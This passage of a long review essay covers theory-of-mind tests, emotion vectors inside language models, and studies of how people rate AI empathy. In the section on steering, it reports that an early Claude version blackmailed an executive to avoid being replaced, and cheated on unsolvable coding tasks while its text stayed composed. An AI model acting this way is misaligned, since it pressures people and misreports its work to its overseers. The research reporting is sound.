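The players always know how much the other knows. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly small or medium-sized open ones, in 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, chose the expected word nearly every time under the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in only 20% to 30% of games when the surgeon was uninformed, usually because the tailor overlooked the surgeon's ignorance. When neither player knew the other, they mostly chose the word for their own job. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled under this condition unless the prompt told it to consider what each player knew about the other.

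Rocca and colleagues also had each model's written reasoning checked for mistakes. Many failures happened because the model confused what one player knew with what both knew. In others, it described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word, much as GPT-4o did with Mary's crisps.

One reason to be cautious about these results is that Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game, invented the scenarios and judged the reasoning, so its own word associations may have given it an advantage. The players in each game were also copies of the same model, which makes it easier for them to agree. The answer "bicycle" is disputable too, because a shrewd tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues haven't yet had pairs of people play the game, so nobody knows how often people would choose "bicycle".

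### Outguessing an opponent

Two players with the same goal can help each other, but opponents try not to be understood. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer programs. "Mentalization" here means inferring what others believe and intend, and using those inferences to decide what to do.

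In the inspection game, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who can inspect or not. Shirking is the better choice when the employer doesn't inspect. The program adapts to the player over 150 rounds, so a player who always makes the same choice soon does badly. People averaged about 27 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 26.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, and DeepSeek, which shirked in almost 99% of rounds, averaged 18.0.

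Sohail and colleagues then asked the weaker models to predict the employer's move before each round. GPT-4.1 rose to 27.8, DeepSeek to 25.1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. These last two models must have gained mainly from no longer repeating themselves, which makes a player harder to exploit even if she has no idea what her opponent is thinking.

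GPT-5 did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors played against three opponents. The simplest opponent did not reason about the player. The second predicted the player's move and tried to beat it, and the third also took into account that the player was making predictions. To win, the player had to think exactly one step further than the opponent. Sohail and colleagues inferred the depth of reasoning from the sequence of moves. GPT-5 seemed to think one step further than all three opponents, but people clearly did so only against the simplest. GPT-5 also scored higher against the more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse as their opponents improved.

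People had three seconds to choose each move. GPT-5 had no such limit and received the previous moves as text, so it didn't have to remember them. Its advantage may therefore come as much from time and memory as from insight. Because the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, a player good at spotting patterns might beat them without attributing beliefs to anyone. Players who more often reasoned at the right depth didn't score significantly higher, which also makes it harder to say why GPT-5 won.

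### The failures that remain

The strongest models tested now pass the standard false-belief task, including the version about beliefs about beliefs, and most of Ullman's altered versions. GPT-5 can also use what it infers about someone's beliefs to choose actions almost as well as it can state those beliefs, at least in a simulated building where all the relevant information is written down.

In the remaining failures, the model missed something that follows from the information given but that the prompt didn't point out, such as what Adu can see as he walks in or what a surgeon can't know about a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better once the prompt mentioned what the players knew about each other, and older models did better once someone spelled out what transparency means. A grieving woman's friend has to realise without such prompts that she will see her father's coat in the hall when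 she gets home, or that she may not yet know her brother is on his way.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and developers have since released stronger models. They may no longer fail these tests.

### Tests on real people

Real people hold opinions they haven't stated and react in ways no experimenter has programmed. A preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

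Such persuasiveness doesn't necessarily require a good understanding of the audience, because a speaker can also win people over with many relevant facts. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, supports this explanation. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, tailoring messages to the individual made little difference, while filling them with factual claims made them considerably more persuasive. The methods that made messages more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

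The 2026 result therefore shows that AI systems can change what people do, which matters a great deal whether or not the systems understand anyone. To test how much this effect depends on understanding, researchers could give a system another person's replies in place of the listener's. If it persuaded listeners just as well, its success would depend little on responding to what they said.

A study published in *PNAS* in October 2026 found that social media posts written by AI systems to imitate people can still be distinguished from human ones. This is evidence against the claim that language models can already fully reproduce human behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether they understand people. A psychotherapist may know exactly why her teenage patient is angry and still be unable to write a post that his friends would believe was his. A good impressionist can also capture a politician's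 way of speaking without knowing what he believes. Developers also train assistants to write clearly and politely, which may make them worse at imitating how people argue online.

### What a pass proves

De Haan and colleagues explicitly adopt the behavioural account. By that standard, GPT-5's results are direct evidence that it understands what people in short stories and simple simulated worlds believe. The evidence is stronger than it was in 2023 because the tasks are newer and more varied, and some require the model to act. The evidence doesn't yet cover long, unscripted conversations with people who are upset.

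A behaviourist also has to decide how many failures to allow. Participants in Slater and colleagues' experiment failed 45% of the false-belief tasks, but nobody would conclude that they lack theory of mind, because they may have misread the goals or lost track of the steps. If we make these allowances for people, it may be fair to make them for a model that fails one task in five. But we have far more evidence about people, because we have watched them deal with each other's beliefs all our lives.

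On the functional account, passing a test doesn't settle the main question, which depends on how the model produced its answer. The model might store a single record of where Olivia thinks the laptop is and use it for everything it says or does about her. Or it might use one set of learned patterns to answer questions about such stories and another to move people between rooms.

Slater and colleagues' results hint that GPT-5 relies on separate habits rather than a single record. If it used a single record, errors in that record should often make it fail both the questions and the active version of the same task. It failed both versions of 28 of the 440 false-belief tasks, not many more than the 21 or so we would expect if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. But GPT-5 might also keep an accurate record and make unrelated slips when using it, as people do when they know where their keys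 are but walk to the wrong room. To find out which is true, researchers would have to look for such a record inside the model and replace it, as others did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas.

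## Signs of emotion inside models, and attempts to build empathy in

Some research groups have looked inside language models for records of what characters believe and for patterns that go with emotions. Most studies of emotion in these models rely on evidence that is easier to gather. Some give a model a questionnaire about its feelings, and others tell it something upsetting and check whether its answers change.

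### Questionnaires

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven language models psychological tests designed for people, including three that measured cognitive empathy. In the first, the test-taker reads about a situation and says which emotion it would cause. GPT-4o got 80% right, compared with 71% for 118 psychology students in Sydney. The second uses stories about misunderstandings, white lies and double bluffs, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got full marks. Williams and Rosman count this as outperforming humans, but the human scores came from children, and the best group were British eight-year-olds. In the third, the test-taker says what people are feeling from pictures of their eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83%, compared with 67% for master's students in Milan, a difference that chance could explain. Claude scored 40%.

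Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. Respondents rate how often each of sixteen statements about their own feelings and behaviour is true of them, and the maximum score is 64. Female psychology students averaged 44.6. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5 and Gemini 12, and five of the other models scored 0. Williams and Rosman conclude that language models have much less affective empathy than people.

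These scores are hard to interpret because half of the statements describe a lack of empathy and earn points when the respondent denies them. A respondent with no feelings could truthfully say that it never gets irritated when someone cries, finds it silly to cry from happiness or changes the subject when a friend mentions a problem. Those three answers are worth 12 points, close to what the best models scored. So the low scores may simply result from claiming to feel nothing. To score 0 by answering the questions, a respondent would have to claim, among other things, that crying always irritates it, so the models that scored 0 more likely declined to answer or failed to follow the format.

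Developers train assistants how to talk about themselves, and many assistants have learned to say they are AI systems without feelings. A company that wanted a warmer product could train the same model to claim deep sympathy, and its score would rise whether or not anything else about it had changed. A person's answers are better evidence because she learned the word "sad" partly from people who saw her crying and told her she was sad, whereas a language model learned it from sentences about other people. The model's answers may be true, but they are weak evidence, whether it scores 14 or 60.

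### Mood induction

A person's mood also affects what she does when nobody asks about it, so psychologists induce a mood in participants and then give them an apparently unrelated task. A team led by the biopsychologist Magdalena Wekenborg tried this on six language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in June 2026. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), the researchers used standard prompts to induce seven states: anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress. They then had the models rate themselves on scales like those used with people.

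The ratings matched the prompts. Wekenborg says in Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026) that after the sadness prompt, a model rated itself as sad but not as disgusted or angry. A breathing exercise then lowered the ratings. The neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea, who comments as an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, notes that a neutral text lowered them far less than the exercise did, so the drop wasn't just due to time passing. He adds that the ratings for sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels.

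Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues had reported something similar for GPT-4 in 2025. On an anxiety questionnaire with scores from 20 to 80, GPT-4 scored about 31 at first, 68 after accounts of traumatic events and 44 after relaxation exercises.

These ratings are self-reports, so the sentence-completion test in Wekenborg's study is more interesting. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, GPT-4o completed sentences after a neutral prompt and after a sad one, and three independent raters judged the endings. More of the endings were negative after the sad prompt, and people with depression show a similar bias. However, the researchers ran this test on only one model and repeated each condition only five times.

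The models may have been following a script, and Wekenborg accepts that a model may recognise the design of the experiment and respond to fit it. The breathing exercise makes this look likely. The researchers gave the models the same instructions they give people, which include sitting very calmly, but a language model can't sit or breathe, so it can't get the direct physical effects that slow breathing has on a person. The simplest explanation for any change in the models is that in human writing, people usually feel calmer after breathing exercises.

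The sentence-completion test only partly avoids the objection. A language model continues a text in keeping with what came before, and gloomy endings are more probable after a sad story. A model could produce them without representing itself as sad or in any other state. Wekenborg replies that the output changes either way and that this is what matters. She is right as far as a hospital choosing whether to use a chatbot is concerned, because if a distressed patient's messages make the chatbot's replies gloomier, the patient may be worse off whatever the cause. But her reply doesn't show whether the model was in a state that resembles sadness.

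Human participants also play along sometimes, and psychologists can check for this by measuring their heart rate or stress hormones. With a language model, researchers can measure the activity inside the network far more completely than anyone can measure activity in a brain.

### Directions that stand for emotions

As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a list of numbers, typically several thousand. A direction is a pattern of change in that list, in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. If the numbers shift in the same direction whenever a text is about grief, that direction may be how the model represents grief.

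*The Geometry of Yes*, an online essay about the open model Qwen 2.5-32B, explains how to find such directions:

1. Generate 600 stories for each emotion on a range of everyday topics, and 600 neutral stories on the same topics.
2. Run the stories through the model and record the numbers in each layer.
3. Average the numbers over all the words in a story, then over all the stories about one emotion.
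4. Find the main ways in which the neutral stories differ from one another, which reflect topic and grammar, and remove them.

The result is the emotion vector, v. To measure how strongly it is present at a given point in new text, researchers take the model's list of numbers at that point, a, and compute a · v, multiplying each number in a by the matching number in v and adding up the results. To strengthen the emotion, they replace a with a + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the emotion. Researchers call this steering, and use it to test whether the vector affects what the model does.

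Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports the best-known use of this method. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each emotion. The resulting vectors were most active on passages that clearly involved the matching emotion, and similar emotions had similar vectors.

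In one test, a user says he has taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector became less active. The "afraid" vector can't have been responding to frightening words, because the words were the same in every prompt.

In the steering experiments, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased this rate, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. The effects of other vectors also made some psychological sense. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more frequent,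 as did a moderate increase in "anger". After a large increase in "anger", the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage.

The "desperate" vector also grew more active each time Claude failed at a programming task that it couldn't solve honestly, and steering with it made Claude cheat more often. In some of these cases, the text remained composed and methodical. A model's words may therefore not reflect its internal state, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires.

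In the example most relevant to empathy, a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now", and the "loving" vector becomes active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. If the vector does what its name suggests, it resembles empathic concern more than affective empathy. But this is only one example, and Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude's replies to unhappy people would be worse without the vector.

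The vectors also differ from human emotions in duration, because they mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear and may return to representing Claude's own reactions when the story ends. A woman who has lost her father, by contrast, remains sad while she reads a cheerful story to her son. If she tells Claude about her loss, it can refer to her grief later in the conversation by processing her earlier messages again, which is more like rereading notes than staying in a mood.

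### Whether the directions really stand for emotions

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. Stories about desperate people are full of deadlines, debts and failed attempts, so a vector derived from them might mean "someone is running out of options". Anthropic's researchers admit that the settings of the stories may partly confound their vectors, but the paper argues that this understates the problem. Both interpretations predict most of the results, including the effects of steering, because a model that represents itself as running out of options would presumably also cut corners.

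One way to test whether a vector represents an emotion or a situation would be to keep the events the same and vary the emotion. At a funeral after a long illness, one daughter may be overcome with grief and another mostly relieved. A vector that represents the situation should be about equally active for both. If vectors for grief and relief distinguish the two daughters when the text gives only indirect clues, it becomes much more plausible that they represent emotions.

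The situational interpretation also leaves room for emotion in models. Vaidya's argument that a machine could be angry relies on the view that emotions are judgements. On that view, being afraid is largely a matter of judging that one is in danger, so something that registers danger to the system and changes its behaviour accordingly would be a good part of the way to fear. It still wouldn't be enough, since a smoke detector also registers danger.

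*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests a more basic worry, that the vectors might reflect vocabulary. Anthropic had told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms in the stories, so that the vectors would capture the concept and not the word. But a story about grief still tends to contain words such as "funeral" and "empty". The critique uses static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and which ignore word order. Averaging these word vectors over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion. So identifying an emotion from a model's activity doesn't show that the model represents emotions more richly than a word list does.

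That critique doesn't apply to the Tylenol prompts, where only a number changes, or to the steering experiments, because its method can't test them. *World Properties without World Models* identifies these as the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself, so they are the results to rely on.

Independent checks are difficult because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters. Other researchers have turned to models whose parameters they can inspect. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) do this for emotion vectors in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. In *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a team led by Wang went into finer detail and mapped "emotion circuits", the particular components of a network that help produce emotional language.

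Researchers can also use steering to test whether a model's reports about itself are connected to what is happening inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the vector for a concept, such as shouting, to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. So some self-reports may depend on internal states and not just on learned phrases. But the model usually missed the concept, so its reports are of limited use, and noticing a concept is different from feeling something.

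### Records of what someone believes

The same methods can locate beliefs. Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave two small open models stories such as one in which a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. A simple statistical classifier could determine from the models' internal activity whether a statement such as "the jug contains oat milk" was true, and separately whether Noor believed it. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity along the directions the classifier had found, the models' answers to questions about beliefs changed considerably.

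Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out more of how Llama 3 70B tracks what characters believe. The team included Natalie Shapira, who had compared such models to Clever Hans. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and may or may not see what the other does. Llama gives each character, container and drink an internal tag based on the order in which they appear, and stores the tags that belong together in the same place. To answer what Bob thinks is in the bottle, it finds the tags for Bob and the bottle, retrieves the drink's tag and uses it to retrieve the word. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, Llama creates another tag, which it uses to add what she did to his beliefs. When the researchers copied these tags from one story into another, the answers changed as they had predicted.

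This is much better evidence than a test score. It shows that at least one model keeps a record of who saw what and uses that record to answer questions, and that it learned to do so without anyone designing the tags. But the stories are a few sentences long and follow a fixed pattern. Prakash and colleagues only asked questions about them, so their results don't show whether a model such as GPT-5 uses the same record both to answer questions about Olivia and to decide where to send her. The results are also evidence only of cognitive empathy.

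### Robots with needs of their own

Some researchers want to produce affective empathy deliberately, and several think this requires a body that can come to harm. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews about three decades of this work, most of which dealt with expression. In the 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that responded to people with suitable expressions and tones of voice. Later designers gave virtual characters rules for when to smile or look concerned. Neither Kismet nor these characters had anything to gain or lose from a conversation.

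Lim and Yalçin draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that feelings express how well or badly an organism is doing. A newborn cries when it is hungry or cold, because its survival depends on staying within certain limits. A robot also has limits, so a low battery is a little like hunger and an overheating motor is a little like a fever. But robot vacuum cleaners already return to their chargers when the battery runs low, and nobody takes this as a sign that they have feelings.

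Lim and Yalçin suggest bringing robots closer to feeling by giving them a counterpart to the insula, a brain region that responds to a person's own pain and to a partner's. Every problem would pass through it, so a low battery and a blocked wheel would both register as "bad" and could then affect anything the robot does. They accept that the robot would still feel nothing if programmers simply listed the bad states and the responses to them. It would also have to learn from experience what the states mean, as children do. Lim and Hiroshi Okuno built a simple version, in which human caregivers comforted, praised and scolded a robot so that it would learn to connect tones of voice with its own physical states. Lim and Yalçin say that fuller emotional development would take much more learning.

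They argue for a similar history by analogy with castles. A theme-park castle may have all the right towers, but it would seem more authentic if craftsmen had built it with traditional techniques. The analogy explains why people might find a robot with such a history more convincing, but not why the history should matter to whether the robot feels anything. A functionalist would say that only the resulting organisation matters to that.

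Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) tested in simulation whether needs of this kind lead to helping. They trained pairs of agents to keep their own energy levels healthy in simple worlds where one agent could, for example, pass food to the other. In one version, an agent could see how hungry its partner was. In the other, the partner's hunger also changed the agent's own internal state. The agents learned to help only in the second version.

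This result is weaker evidence than it seems for comparing a system that has only cognitive empathy to a psychopath. The agents had no goals except their own well-being, so they had no reason to help unless a partner's hunger affected it. If a designer had rewarded them directly for keeping the partner fed, they would presumably have helped without sharing its hunger.

The agents also learned something closer to personal distress than to concern, since helping relieved their own discomfort. In experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues in the early 1980s, people watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Those mainly distressed usually left if leaving was easy, while those mainly concerned for her usually offered to take her place. A robot that shares people's pain might likewise learn to avoid people in pain. Lim and Yalçin mention a worse possibility, that a machine driven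 to reduce its own pain might try to eliminate whatever causes it, including the people who came to it for empathy.

### Using one's own machinery to model others

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has suggested that empathy might not need to be designed into AI. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed that human empathy arises because we model other people with the same circuits we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. A capable AI might do the same for the same reason. He expected that such an AI would be sentient, and that it would therefore be easier to make it care about all sentient life than about humans alone.

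The suggestion is a version of the simulation account of how people understand each other, and it rests on the same evidence. Singer's study of couples and Calder's patient with weakened disgust both suggest that people use some of the same processes to feel an emotion and to understand it in someone else. But sharing these processes doesn't guarantee concern for the other person. A poker player may imagine how she would feel in her opponent's position and use this to take his money.

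Anthropic's results give the idea some support. A "desperate" vector became active while Claude read other characters' desperate emails, and the same vector was active later when Claude decided to blackmail. So the model uses one representation both for other people and for the character it plays. But it learned in the reverse order from the one Sutskever describes. A child has feelings first and then uses them to understand others. Claude acquired its emotion vectors mostly in the first stage of training, while learning to predict what other people write, and only afterwards used them for a character of its own. This could still lead it to treat others' troubles like its own, but it could also mean that its "own" emotions are only those of one more character.

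Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio (2024) tried to increase such overlap through training. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or someone else, and adjusted the model until its internal activity for the two was more alike. They then tested whether it would deceive a burglar called Bob. In the test, the model has something valuable in one room and something cheap in another, and has to point Bob to one of the rooms. Mistral 7B, a small model, misled him 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards. In two larger models, deception fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%.

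These are large effects from a small amount of training, and they may help make AI systems more honest, but they are weaker evidence of empathy. Helping a burglar find the laptop is honest, but it isn't what we would normally hope for from someone who cares about others. The models may also have learned only to give Bob the answer they would have given about themselves.

Too much overlap would also be a problem, because empathy requires keeping track of whose feeling is whose. A model that represented Sally exactly as it represents itself would expect her to know that the marble is in the box, the mistake three-year-olds make. Similarly, someone whose father has died gets little help from a friend who reacts as if his own father had died.

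### What a functionalist can conclude, and felt experience

A functionalist who accepts the steering results can conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has states that play part of the role of human emotions. Danger and failure activate these states, which change the model's choices in ways that depend on the emotion. But fear or grief plays a much larger role in a person, including lasting moods, effects on memory and attention, and wishes that persist when nobody is talking to that person. Functionalists disagree about how much of this role a state must fill to count as an emotion, and the measurements can't resolve this disagreement.

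There is less evidence for affective empathy. To establish it, researchers would need to find that a user's sadness activates a matching state in the model's own character, not just a description of the user. They would also need to find that weakening this state makes the model's replies less attentive to what a bereaved user needs. Anthropic's methods seem suitable for testing this.

None of this would establish that the model feels anything, and Anthropic says its findings don't show whether language models have subjective experiences. Neuroscientists can link activity in the insula to felt pain because they started with people whose reports of pain nobody seriously doubted. There is no such starting point with a language model. Researchers named the "desperate" vector after the stories they used to find it, and it would affect behaviour in the same way whether or not a feeling came with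 it. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us anything even about how brains process emotion.

A theory of consciousness could help establish whether a model with internal signs of emotion feels anything, but the leading theories have different implications for machines. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared space from which many specialised processes can use it. Researchers can look for such a space in a language model, and those who accept the theory would count a good match as evidence of consciousness. But the theory's supporters tested it on people, and many of them take it to explain which information a person can report and use. That leaves open whether a machine with the same arrangement would feel anything. According to integrated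 information theory, the best-known rival, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs.

This uncertainty also affects people who want to build robots that feel. Lim and Yalçin ask whether it would be wrong to make a robot's sympathy authentic by giving it the ability to suffer. The builders might succeed without knowing it, because a robot in real distress would pass all the same tests as one that only acted distressed.

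## How people judge and use AI empathy

Many people already turn to AI for comfort. CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* reports that in a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Nobody can yet measure whether a language model feels anything, but psychologists can measure how its replies affect readers. Most experiments on such replies measure how empathetic people find them, or outcomes such as loneliness and depression.

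### Ratings by people who don't know the source

In the simplest study design, people rate replies without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on Reddit. Clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. The comparison favored ChatGPT, because the doctors were volunteers whose answers averaged about 50 words, while ChatGPT's averaged about 200. But in a 2024 study, 64 patients also rated ChatGPT's answers higher for empathy, giving them 4.18 out of 5 and expert physicians' answers 2.70.

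AusDoc's *We've built a system where AI provides the empathy* describes a review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, in which AI systems scored higher than health professionals on empathy in 13 of 15 studies. The review reports that all the comparisons used text and that most of the studies measured empathy with a single score. In their CNA article, the psychologists Sarah Walker and Belén López-Pérez cite another review, of 23 studies, in which people generally rated AI messages as more empathic than human ones. Researchers call this the "AI advantage".

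In four experiments with 556 participants, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that people rated AI replies as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders. However, the raters were onlookers, and someone reading about a stranger's divorce may want a different kind of reply than the person going through it.

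Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) therefore had the people with the problem judge the replies. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. They felt more heard when the AI had written the reply. The AI also judged their emotions more accurately than the human responders did. Because accuracy was measured against the participants' own reports, this is evidence of cognitive empathy and not only of perceived empathy.

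### Where the advantage comes from

Walker, López-Pérez and their colleagues at Durham and Manchester tried to find out why people prefer AI messages. They ran five experiments with 1,233 people, using everyday upsets such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. In one experiment, 390 participants imagined a situation that involved anger, sadness or fear, then read a message written by a person or a language model. They rated the AI messages as more supportive for anger and fear, but not reliably so for sadness. In the fear scenario, the AI messages made people calmer than the human messages did, but did not reduce their fear any more.

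The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports that adding or removing a sentence such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful people found a message. Specific, practical suggestions, such as a breathing technique, made messages more comforting whether a human or an AI had written them. When human messages included comparable help, people judged them just as supportive as the AI's.

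Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have little to do with empathy. A breathing exercise can calm someone even if whoever suggested it didn't understand why she was upset. This might also explain why the AI had no advantage for sadness, since practical steps can help more with an argument about chores than with a death.

Yin and colleagues reached a different conclusion about practical help: they thought too many suggestions could make people feel less heard. In their study, the AI gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than people did. The two findings are compatible if feeling calmer and feeling heard depend on different things. People may also respond better to a single manageable suggestion than to a list.

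Nobody told participants in the British experiments who had written the messages, but Durham University's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports that many guessed correctly. According to the University of Manchester, guessing correctly did not reduce the benefit in the studies where people preferred the AI messages.

Other researchers attribute the high ratings to what models learn from human writing. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics that people use in empathic messages, such as paraphrasing what the other person said. They found that language models consistently combine these tactics into a template that readers like. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares the result to averaging many people's guesses at a cow's weight, where individual errors cancel out. "We are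 getting a synthesis of human empathy," he said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

*Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* tested whether people write worse messages than GPT-4 because they don't try hard enough. The project had 3,740 participants, and the task was to describe a bad situation in a way that made it less upsetting. GPT-4 did better than trained people. The researchers gave participants an incentive to try harder, and attributed the gap to skill rather than effort.

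A system that relies on a template may still have understood something. Doctors also learn stock phrases for breaking bad news, and they still have to work out which one a particular patient needs. People who rate a single message without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it can't easily tell a well-chosen phrase from one that would have suited almost anybody.

### The same text with a different label

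Researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of their source by giving everyone the same kind of text and varying what they say about its author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and it made them feel better. They rated it lower if they suspected, without prompting, that the supposed person had used AI.

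The effect is fairly small. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a plan for repeating one of the studies, gives that study's effect size as a Cohen's d of 0.34. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. At 0.34, if we picked one person from each group at random, the one told "human" would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

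Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found a similar effect for medical advice in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. About 1,050 people read advice labelled as the work of a doctor, an AI system or a doctor using AI. Advice labelled as a doctor's seemed more empathic than advice labelled as an AI's (d = 0.27). Advice labelled as the work of a doctor using AI seemed no more empathic than advice labelled as an AI's.

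Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that in Yin and colleagues' study, AI replies no longer had an advantage when replies were correctly labelled as AI or human, and the two were rated about equal. In Ovsyannikova's own experiments, people still preferred the AI's replies after learning who had written them. The difference may be that Yin's participants were reading replies about their own lives, while Ovsyannikova's were onlookers, who have less reason to care whether anybody was really listening.

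### Which parts of empathy people attribute to AI

Labelling a reply as human or AI might matter only for some parts of empathy. Rubin and colleagues tested this by having the AI write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. People rated the replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under either label, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. They rated the other replies higher when these were labelled as human. People therefore seem willing to accept that a machine understands them, but less willing to accept that it shares their feelings or cares.

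Festor and colleagues studied relationship advice, measured each part of empathy separately, and got a partly different result. They used both human and AI texts and varied the labels independently, so some people read AI advice labelled as human and others read human advice labelled as AI. In the first experiment, with 641 people, readers of the AI texts thought the author was better at detecting the other person's emotions (d = 0.50) and more motivated to engage with them empathetically (d = 0.34). Readers saw no difference in whether the author seemed to share the person's emotions. The second experiment, with 500 people, showed the same pattern.

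Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against text labeled as AI-written is only limited. Their first experiment found no significant effect of the label, but it was a weak test, because 288 of the original 931 participants couldn't remember what the researchers had told them about the author. In the second experiment, which repeated the label on every page, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and shared emotion (d = 0.21).

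The disagreement with Rubin and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Festor and colleagues counted an effect only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1% of the time. The label's effect on perceived motivation in the second experiment narrowly missed this standard, at 1.2%. In the first experiment, texts labeled as AI received slightly lower average ratings on every measure than texts labeled as human, whether an AI or a human had written them. The researchers also used the texts that earlier readers had found most human-like, which may have weakened the effect of the AI label.

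Researchers who had readers rate human and AI texts interpret their results on shared emotion as support for the claim by Montemayor and colleagues that AI faces an in-principle obstacle to empathy. But readers' ratings can't establish what a machine is capable of, and these readers thought the human and AI texts conveyed shared emotion about equally well.

### What people choose

People don't usually have a reply assigned to them at random. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies and told them truthfully who had written each one. In one scenario, the participant goes to her parents' house to tell her father how much she cares about him, finds an ambulance outside and learns that he has died in his sleep. She then picks from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI",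 reads the reply and rates it.

| Experiment by Wenger and colleagues | Participants | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering, online sample | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Good and bad events, with selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two experiments. In the third, Wenger and colleagues used replies that earlier raters had found highly empathic, along with some by crisis responders, and the AI's lead shrank considerably. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose who should respond to each, and later received one or two real replies. The AI still had a small lead.

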